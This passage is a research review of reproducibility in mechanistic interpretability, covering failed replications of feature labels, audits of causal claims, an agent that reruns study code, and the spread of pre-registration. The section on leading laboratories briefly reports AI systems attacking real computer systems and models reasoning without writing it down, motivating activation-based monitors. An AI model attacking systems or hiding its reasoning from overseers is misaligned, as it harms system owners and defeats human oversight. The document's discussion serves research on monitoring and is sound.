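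The team reproduced the basic results. A feature labelled "mentions of coffee and related terms" responded to coffee in English, German and Japanese. Its activation rose steadily across four sets of sentences, which ranged from physics to cappuccino. When the team amplified the feature, the model completed "My favorite drink is" with coffee instead of a margarita. Features for more abstract concepts, including regret and hypothetical statements, also worked.

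Other features did not match their labels:

| What the label led them to expect | What happened |
|---|---|
| A feature for "references to coffee" responds to coffee. | It responded to the letters "coff". Suppressing it made the model write "casket" instead of "coffin". |
| A feature for exposure to hazards or influential experiences ignores other uses of the word. | It also responded to exposure in photography. |
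| A feature for climate change is active on texts about the climate. | It was active on almost 97% of all tokens. |
| Amplifying a feature for tennis makes the model name tennis as its favourite sport. | A weak boost changed the answer from baseball to soccer, and a stronger one changed it to tennis. |

The team also compared five coffee-related features from the same layer. For each feature, they listed ten words or phrases that fitted its label and expected that feature to respond more strongly than the other four. This happened for only two of the five lists, so an engineer who wanted to steer the model towards café culture could not rely on the labels to pick the right feature.

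Ronge and colleagues acknowledge that their examples are not representative, because they lacked the resources for a systematic study. They argue that even a few easily found failures matter if people want to use the method for safety. This is reasonable, but Anthropic had claimed only that many features were interpretable, and counterexamples can't refute that without a failure rate. The labels also came from a different automated system, so some of the errors may be in the labels rather than the features.

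The steering failures have another weakness. The team let the model choose its words partly at random and fixed the random seed so that others could reproduce each text, but a fixed seed does not show whether a text is typical. Any small disturbance might have tipped the model from baseball to soccer. A replication needs the same statistical care as the original study, and the team could have tested this possibility by generating many answers and by steering with random features of the same strength.

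### When a replication fails

A failed replication may mean that the original result was wrong, that it holds only in some models, or that the second team made a mistake. When Roe complained about unreliable papers, one commenter asked whether Roe had emailed the authors about missing details.

Even competent researchers sometimes fail to replicate a result. In *The reliability of replications*, Breznau, Rinke and colleagues (2025) asked 85 teams to recalculate the results of one social science study. Teams with the original code matched the original sign and statistical significance 95.7% of the time, compared with 89.3% for teams with only a written description. Without code, roughly one result in ten came out differently, although the teams collected no new data. Interpretability experiments involve more choices, so one failed replication without the original code is weak evidence that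 a result is false.

The objection has limits. Other researchers have little reason to build on a result if only the original team can get it and the paper doesn't explain how. Replicators can also show their skill by starting with a test that should work. Ronge and colleagues did this with the first coffee feature, which makes it harder to blame their later failures on incompetence.

Closed models make the problem worse, because outsiders can't repeat an experiment on the internal activations of Claude. In another experiment, Lindsey added the direction for a concept to a model's activations and tested whether the model noticed anything unusual. *Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama 3.1 405B* reports no successes in 400 trials. If the true success rate were 1% and the trials were independent, 400 straight failures would happen less than 2% of the time, so the effect is probably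 very rare or absent in this setup. The post's tentative explanation, that Anthropic trains its models differently, may be right, but nobody outside the company can rule out the alternatives.

*Reproducing Emotion Vector Part I*, which tries to reproduce another Anthropic result on Llama, identifies closed weights and unreleased code as the main obstacles. Anthropic has taken one step to help by publishing outside commentaries from Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, and from Neel Nanda, whose commentary includes an independent replication of some of the company's findings on an open model.

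### Who pays, and who can insist

The mechanisms differ in what they catch, and most of them depend on goodwill:

| Mechanism | What it can catch | What it tends to miss | Main cost | Who can insist on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checklist | Missing error bars, code or details | A bad measure with correct error bars | Authors' and reviewers' time | Conferences |
| Rerunning the code | Wrong numbers, missing files | Errors built into the code | Up to about $5,000 for each new model | Nobody at present |
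| Repeating the study on other models | Claims that are too general | A flaw in a measure that both studies use | Weeks of skilled work without a normal publication | Funders, if they pay for it |
| Continuous public review | Anything a reader notices | Papers that nobody rereads | Running the site and keeping its users | Nobody at present |
| Tracking what claims depend on | Conclusions that outlive a refuted assumption | Assumptions that nobody recorded | Entering and checking every link | Nobody at present |

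Lan and colleagues and the Second Look organisers both acknowledge that replication earns little credit. Second Look responds by giving the work to people at the start of their careers, for whom a careful replication is good training and a way into the field. It planned to begin its reruns on new models with one part-time undergraduate. Money does not seem to be the main obstacle. In reply to Roe's complaint, one reader offered $500 for a single replication, half for an honest attempt and half if the paper failed to replicate. Another said they would probably give at least $100,000 to an organisation that did this work well.

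That bounty would pay twice as much for a failed replication as for a successful one, which would give the replicator a reason to find a failure. A flat fee, with the plan registered in advance, would be better. Conferences could also accept replications as papers, as the BlackboxNLP workshop began doing in 2026 with its Reproducibility Challenge, so that researchers would earn ordinary academic credit for them.

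Lan and colleagues list enforcement among the problems they have not solved. They expect demand to come from regulated fields such as medicine and lending, where someone has to justify relying on a model. But the rules they cite require understandable explanations without specifying a method, so a company can usually comply without making any claim about circuits or features. Until regulators or customers ask for evidence of that kind, only conferences can routinely reject papers that lack it.

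## Whether published practice has changed

Apart from conference checklists, almost nothing forces interpretability researchers to adopt the proposed practices, so any change so far has been mostly voluntary. To show that a practice has spread, someone would have to measure it the same way in comparable papers from before and after the proposals. Nobody seems to have done this for interpretability.

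The number of careful papers can rise without any change in practice, because the total number of papers is rising too. *The Story is Not the Science* (Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026) reports that submissions to the machine-learning conference NeurIPS grew from 1,420 in 2013 to 21,575 in 2025. The share of careful papers can also rise simply because the mix of papers changes. Suppose 60% of papers about interpretability methods compare their results with a random network, but only 10% of papers that use those methods to explain a model do so. If methods papers grow from 10% to 30% of the field, the overall share making this comparison rises from 15% to 25%, even though the rate within each group stays the same.

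The available evidence is a few audits, each done once on a single set of papers, and individual papers that follow one or more of the proposed practices.

### Two audits of causal claims

Lin and Liu published two audits along with their rule for disclosing causal assumptions. In the smaller one, one coder searched the text of 10 well-known papers. None had a section on identification assumptions, though six discussed some of them. Five treated a validation score, such as faithfulness, as support for a causal claim without stating what else the claim requires, and three more did so with caveats.

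Five of the papers carry the date 2023 and five the date 2024, so the codes can be split by year:

| What the coder found | 2023 (5 papers) | 2024 (5 papers) |
|---|---|---|
| A section on identification assumptions | 0 | 0 |
| Some discussion of assumptions | 2 | 4 |
| A sensitivity analysis | 0 | 3 |
| A clear line between validation scores and causal assumptions | 0 | 2 |

The table is very weak evidence for the rapid improvement it appears to show. If three of ten papers have a sensitivity analysis, chance alone will put all three in the same year about one time in six. Lin and Liu also picked the papers deliberately, and the two 2024 papers that draw a clear line are both critiques of existing methods. Both years came before Lin and Liu's proposal, so the table could at most show what was happening without it.

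Some of the codes are debatable too. The coder recorded neither a falsifiability test nor a sensitivity analysis for Wang and colleagues' paper on the indirect object identification (IOI) circuit, although they had reported that their circuit failed a completeness test.

Lin and Liu report that none of the 30 papers in the larger audit had a dedicated section on assumptions. However, the two coders saw only each paper's title, abstract, research area, venue and year, which can't show whether the main text has such a section. The result therefore provides almost no evidence about the papers themselves, but it suggests that people who read only the abstracts won't learn what the causal claims depend on.

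The coders also looked for papers that offered a validation score in place of causal assumptions. They found 19 if one resolves their disagreements in the papers' favour and 26 if one resolves them the other way. How far they agreed can be measured by Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa measures agreement between coders, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. The coders agreed 57% of the time on whether a paper disclosed its assumptions, but kappa was only 0.26 because chance alone would have produced about 42% agreement. Kappa was 0.43 for the question about validation scores. When another person recoded the 30 papers, kappa between the new and earlier codes for disclosure was 0.08. A later audit with different coders could therefore easily find a large change in disclosure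 even if practice had stayed the same.

The results differed by type of research. Using the count of 19, all six papers on sparse autoencoders (SAEs) and all three on causal abstraction substituted a score for assumptions, compared with two of the seven on activation patching. Lin and Liu suggest that the literature on misleading patches has made patching researchers more careful, which is plausible. The difference is the closest thing in either audit to a sign that criticism changes practice, but nobody coded patching papers from before the criticism, so it may always have been there.

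### Running the code behind 30 studies

Bai and colleagues built MechEvalAgent, an AI system that reads a study's report and code, runs the code, attempts a replication without seeing the report, and tests the findings on a new model or new data. It then answers a checklist of yes-or-no questions about the study. They ran it three times on each of 30 studies and counted an item as passed only if the study passed it in all three runs.

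Of the 30 studies, only 10 were published research by people. AI agents had produced the other 20 for the experiment. Across all 30, over 90% had at least one reproducibility failure, and 80% had at least one coherence failure, which means a mismatch between the plan, code, results and conclusions, or weak support for the conclusions.

Bai and colleagues give few separate figures for the 10 human-written studies, but the rest can be worked out from the totals. All 20 AI-written studies failed the item on statistical reporting, which counts as a coherence failure. Since 24 studies had a coherence failure, 4 of those must be human-written. Reproducibility failures appeared in 28 of the 30 studies, so at most 2 of the human-written ones had none.

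| Result | AI-written (20) | Human-written (10) |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of checklist items passed | 75% to 76% | 78.9% |
| Reported error bars, tests or similar | 0 | 6 |
| At least one coherence failure | 20 | 4 |
| At least one reproducibility failure | 18 to 20 | 8 to 10 |
| At least one failure to generalise | 0 | 3 |

The human studies did much better on statistics and coherence than the headline figures suggest. All the failures to generalise were in human studies, but Bai and colleagues attribute this partly to the tasks, because the published code was often written for a particular type of model.

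"Reproducibility failure" also covers repeated blocks of code and code that the study doesn't need. The human judges and the agent often disagreed about what counted as repetition. The code was often untidy or incomplete, but across all 30 studies, the replication's conclusions differed from the original in only one case. Its numbers differed by more than the allowed 5% in 11 cases.

Some faults were more serious. One published repository, for a method of erasing knowledge from language models, lacked the code for two of the experiments in its paper. Another contained a notebook that would not open. Reviewers who saw only the text could not have noticed either problem.

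The 10 human studies aren't a representative sample of the field. All had public code, and David Bau co-authored seven of them, so the results partly reflect the habits of one laboratory and its collaborators. The studies date from 2022 to 2025, with too few from any one year to show a trend. The statistical reporting figure of 6 out of 10 could still serve as a starting point if someone applied the same checklist to a representative sample of later papers.

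### Missing details in studies of sparse autoencoders

Noël (2026), in *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure*, examined a much narrower question, which is how researchers choose where to measure an SAE feature's importance. To find out how much a feature matters, researchers often remove its contribution at one token and record how much the model's predictions change. A feature may be active at a hundred tokens in the test text, so they have to choose one. They usually choose the token where the feature is most active, and which token that is depends on the SAE.

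Noël compared six SAEs that Google released for the same layer of the same model. Even for closely matching features, two SAEs selected the same token only 30% to 48% of the time, depending on the pair. He then trained six SAEs from the same starting point so that he could compare each feature across all of them. In one model, differences between the SAEs on particular features accounted for 7.6% of the variation in measured effects. Measuring every SAE at the same tokens reduced this share to about zero. In a second model, the share fell from 11.9% to 2.4%, or to 6.3% with another reasonable way of choosing the shared tokens.

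Results can also depend on whether researchers adjust for the size of the intervention, since removing a very active feature changes the model's activations more than removing a less active one. In one comparison, rarely active features in a trained SAE had about 0.68 times the effect of similar features in a random SAE. Measured per unit of change to the activations, the ratio was 1.69, which reversed the conclusion.

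Noël checked five published papers that remove single features and measure the size of the effect. He writes that none reported where they took the measurement, but his own table lists Anthropic's 2024 study of Claude 3 Sonnet as using one hand-picked token, so four out of five is a safer count. None of the five reported adjusting for the size of the intervention as he recommends, though one used a different kind of measure. Noël notes that the researchers may have applied these controls without describing them. An earlier draft of his own paper also left out the position, and he withdrew its main conclusion after controlling for position.

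Four of the papers date from 2023 and 2024, and one from 2026. The 2026 paper omitted the position, as did most of the older ones, but a single paper can't show whether reporting has changed. The reform proposals also hadn't recommended reporting this detail, so its omission is little evidence of whether researchers followed them.

### Habits built into shared software

Many researchers score SAE features with the same few programs, so a flaw in a default setting can affect dozens of papers whose authors never chose that setting. Chen examined one of the scoring tests, in which a language model reads a feature's description and judges whether the marked words in a passage fit it. Neuronpedia stores the results of many of these tests.

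The passages gave away the answer. In the correct examples, the feature's strongest response was usually at the middle token, which was therefore marked. Answering "yes" whenever the middle token was marked, without reading the description, was right 97.9% of the time, averaged over correct and incorrect examples, compared with 83.8% for the language models that had done the scoring. The exact 97.9% figure depends on Chen's reconstruction of the marks from the software's code, because Neuronpedia hadn't stored them. But a rule based only on the number of marks scored 96.9%, and that number doesn't depend on the uncertain part of the reconstruction.

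Most of these runs date from February and March 2025. Chen also found 27 newer runs, made between August 2025 and March 2026, which showed the model the full context instead of a cropped passage. In the newer runs, the incorrect examples still had more marked tokens than the correct ones, so the number of marks could still reveal the answer. These runs covered only 12 features, in a different model.

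This doesn't prove that earlier scores were wrong, because the language models rarely followed the middle-token rule in the few cases where it disagreed with the right answer. But it suggests that anyone could track reform by inspecting successive versions of a public program to see when a random baseline or a better-balanced test became the default. This method would avoid many of the disagreements that made Lin and Liu's codes unreliable.

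### Who pre-registers?

Pre-registration is the clearest hint of change. All the pre-registered interpretability studies described so far date from 2026, and more appeared in the second half of that year, including *Do Active SAE Feature Planes Carry More Holonomy?* (2026), whose result was the opposite of its registered prediction, and *Before the Word* (2026), which used activation patching. Nobody seems to have published yearly counts of pre-registered studies for 2023 to 2026, so it is unclear how fast the practice has grown or what share of papers use it.

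Many of these studies have only one or two authors. Mahale, Bugaud, Zhu, Chen and Noël each wrote alone, while Li worked with Sreedhar and Jiang with Zhang. This may be because a single researcher can adopt pre-registration without persuading a large team. These researchers also have little outside pressure to do so, since *Reproducibility* (2025) reports that AI research venues did not require it.

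AI tools may explain part of the increase, since an agent can write a detailed plan and save a dated copy in minutes. Noël used AI agents to write code, run experiments and draft text, and kept a log of predictions and decision rules. Outside interpretability, *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) describes pre-registered studies that Anthropic's Claude designed, ran and wrote up under a person's direction. A model from another company then reviewed each report, and none passed in fewer than three rounds. Most of the objections concerned the claims in the text rather than the arithmetic. By contrast, none of the AI-written studies that Bai and colleagues tested passed the item on statistical reporting.

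"Pre-registered" doesn't always mean that a plan is in a public registry. *Before the Word* says that its plan was an internal document, fixed with a hash, and *When Better Policies Leave Harder Failures* (2026), a study of systems that monitor whether a task has succeeded, uses the word in the same way. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and it changes if anyone edits the file. Readers can use it to check that the plan is the same only if the authors published the hash before the study. Otherwise the authors could have edited the plan and computed a new hash, so readers have to trust that they didn't.

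Private plans can still come with good safeguards. *Readable Is Not Steerable* (2026) tested whether models of fluids contain physical information that researchers can both read and use for steering. In two of its three studies, the software opened the test data only if the registered plan was in place and unmodified. The paper also labels every result as confirmatory or exploratory, which avoids the problem of mixing the two. *Before the Word* lists its departures from the plan in a table, one of which was a registered check that the first draft had left out.

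A search for the word "pre-registered" would therefore count plans that offer very different levels of protection, and it would miss papers that separate exploration from testing without using the term. *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (2026) used 128 questions to choose which layers to patch, then ran the experiment with those layers fixed on 512 questions from another dataset. This gives much of the protection that a registered plan would give against choosing layers to suit the result.

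### Methods papers and ordinary papers

Most of the studies with the strictest tests are about interpretability methods themselves, which is why Heap and colleagues used random networks and Mahale ran thousands of analyses. Such papers show that the tests are possible, but not that researchers now run them when they want to explain, for example, how a model does arithmetic.

Some ordinary papers offer encouraging examples. The study of models that seek help compared its patches with random changes of the same size, and replaced activations with themselves to check that the procedure itself had no effect. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) tested whether language models choose a rhyme before they reach the end of a line. Patching in the activation for a different rhyme word made Gemma-3-27B produce the other rhyme up to 96% of the time. Two control interventions had almost no effect, with confidence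 intervals that stayed at or below 17%.

The intervals are welcome, but the 96% figure comes from 100 runs with a single pair of rhyme words, "fright" and "fear". An interval calculated from those runs, about 90% to 98%, describes only how reliably the patch works for that pair. An audit that checked only for confidence intervals would count this as a success, even though the main uncertainty is how well the patch works for other rhymes.

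Good controls also predate the recent proposals. Adebayo and colleagues compared saliency maps from trained and random networks in 2018, and Wang and colleagues tested their circuit with random sets of heads in 2022. A control in a 2026 paper therefore doesn't by itself show that practice has changed.

Even if statistical reporting has improved, the proposals may not be the reason. Trott's 2025 paper on whether findings generalise between models includes a completed conference checklist, in which Trott answers the question about statistical significance by stating that the paper reports standard errors and confidence intervals where relevant. Conferences ask this question of papers on every subject, so reporting in interpretability might have improved along with the rest of machine learning.

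Researchers' descriptions of the field in 2026 don't suggest that practice has been transformed. In April, *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) called mechanistic interpretability "largely a qualitative science" that relies more on human judgement than on mathematical principles. In November, *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) said that the field still lacks a general logic for getting from results to claims about mechanisms. Lan and colleagues say that the field has no standardised system for auditing experiments. All three groups are arguing for something they think the field needs, so they have a reason to stress what is missing, and none of them bases these judgements on a count.

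Hu and colleagues describe an older change. Researchers used to be tempted to treat a successful probe as evidence that a model used the information, and later work added interventions to test whether it did. They think a gap remains between showing that a component matters and showing what it does. In their example from neuroscience, briefly silencing one region of a zebra finch's brain disrupts its song at once, but after permanent damage to the same region the bird recovers. The immediate effect came partly from the disturbance to other regions, so it couldn't show what the silenced region normally did. Interpretability researchers face the same difficulty when backup heads take over from disabled ones.

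### What the leading laboratories report

The large AI companies influence practice more than their number of papers suggests, because other researchers copy their methods. A year after Google DeepMind's team announced its pragmatic programme, Lindsey (2026) reported in *Interpretability team priorities update* that a similar shift had taken place at Anthropic over the previous year. The shift was towards work that should help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

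One reason Lindsey gives is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so people who read only a model's text may miss signs of trouble. Anthropic therefore wants monitors that inspect internal activations. Another reason is that the company has had to investigate serious misbehaviour, including attacks by AI systems on real computer systems. Such investigations often depend on what the model was "thinking" when it acted.

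Researchers can test a monitor by measuring how often it catches known misbehaviour and how often it raises a false alarm, and can compare it with a simpler monitor that reads only the text. An explanation of why a model attacked a system is much harder to check, because nobody knows the right answer and the event may be difficult to repeat. The reformers' worries about rival explanations and unstated assumptions apply fully to these investigations. The shift towards practical work makes some of Anthropic's claims easier to test but doesn't remove the need for better standards.

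Anthropic's shorter reports show some of its everyday practice. In *Circuits Updates* (Ayonrinde and Lindsey, 2026), Anthropic asks readers to treat the results like preliminary findings a colleague shares at a lab meeting. The update presents a new version of a tool for reading which concepts a model represents partway through its computation. Ayonrinde and Lindsey compared it with two earlier versions on several tests, and released the code and an interactive demonstration.

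The label marks the work as exploratory, and the released code lets others check it. But the update compares its tool only with others of the same kind, which Orgad and colleagues call grading on a curve. One short update can't show how often the company's full papers include random baselines or simple competing methods, or whether they do so more often than in 2023.

### The comparisons nobody has made

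The evidence on most of the proposed practices is missing either a "before" or an "after", and often both.

| Practice | Best evidence so far | Comparison that is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Stating causal assumptions | Full-text codes for 10 papers from 2023 and 2024 | The same codes for papers written after May 2026 |
| Pre-registration | A cluster of studies from 2026 | The share of papers in each year, with public and private plans counted separately |
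| Error bars and significance tests | 6 of 10 human-written repositories | The same check on papers from each year, and on papers in other fields |
| Random-network baselines | Individual studies, mostly about methods | The share of ordinary papers that include one |
| Several seeds or several models | Individual studies | The share of papers that use more than one, among those that make general claims |
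| Shared benchmarks | Contest entries and a few later papers | The share of new methods that their authors test on one |

Research on neighbouring subjects shows how to fill these gaps. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) covers the main-track papers of five large AI conferences from 2014 to 2024, and lists when each conference introduced reproducibility guidelines. Using entire proceedings avoids picking only famous papers. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers represent the abilities of AI systems, registered its plan on the Open Science Framework, including how it would measure change from year to year. Two people coded a sample to check the results, and the uncertainty estimates allowed for similarities between papers in the same journal.

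A similar audit of interpretability would need far more papers than anyone has coded so far. If the share of papers with a random-network baseline doubled from 10% to 20%, researchers would need about 200 papers from each period to have an 80% chance of detecting the change at the 5% significance level. Lin and Liu had 10 papers whose full text had been searched, and Bai and colleagues had 10 by human authors.

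An audit of published papers is feasible, especially for practices that readers can see in the text. When Bai and colleagues restricted their AI system to written reports, it still agreed with human experts on 85% of the coherence items, which include statistical reporting, but on only 26% of the reproducibility items. Auditors could therefore check hundreds of papers for baselines, seeds and error bars, and run the code for only a smaller random sample. Human judges took an average of 3.35 hours to check each published repository, so 400 would take them about 1,340 hours. The AI system took around an hour per repository.

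Auditors would also have to compare interpretability with another area of machine learning. If the share of papers with error bars rose from 30% to 50% in interpretability and from 30% to 48% in, say, computer vision, the proposals could account for only a small part of the rise. Coders should work without knowing each paper's date where possible, and count methods papers separately.

It may be too soon for such an audit to find much change. Lin and Liu, for example, published their rule only in May 2026. A team that started a project after reading it that month might not present the work at a conference until 2027. Researchers could code the papers from 2023 to 2025 now, before anyone knows the later results, and register the same coding rules for the 2027 papers.
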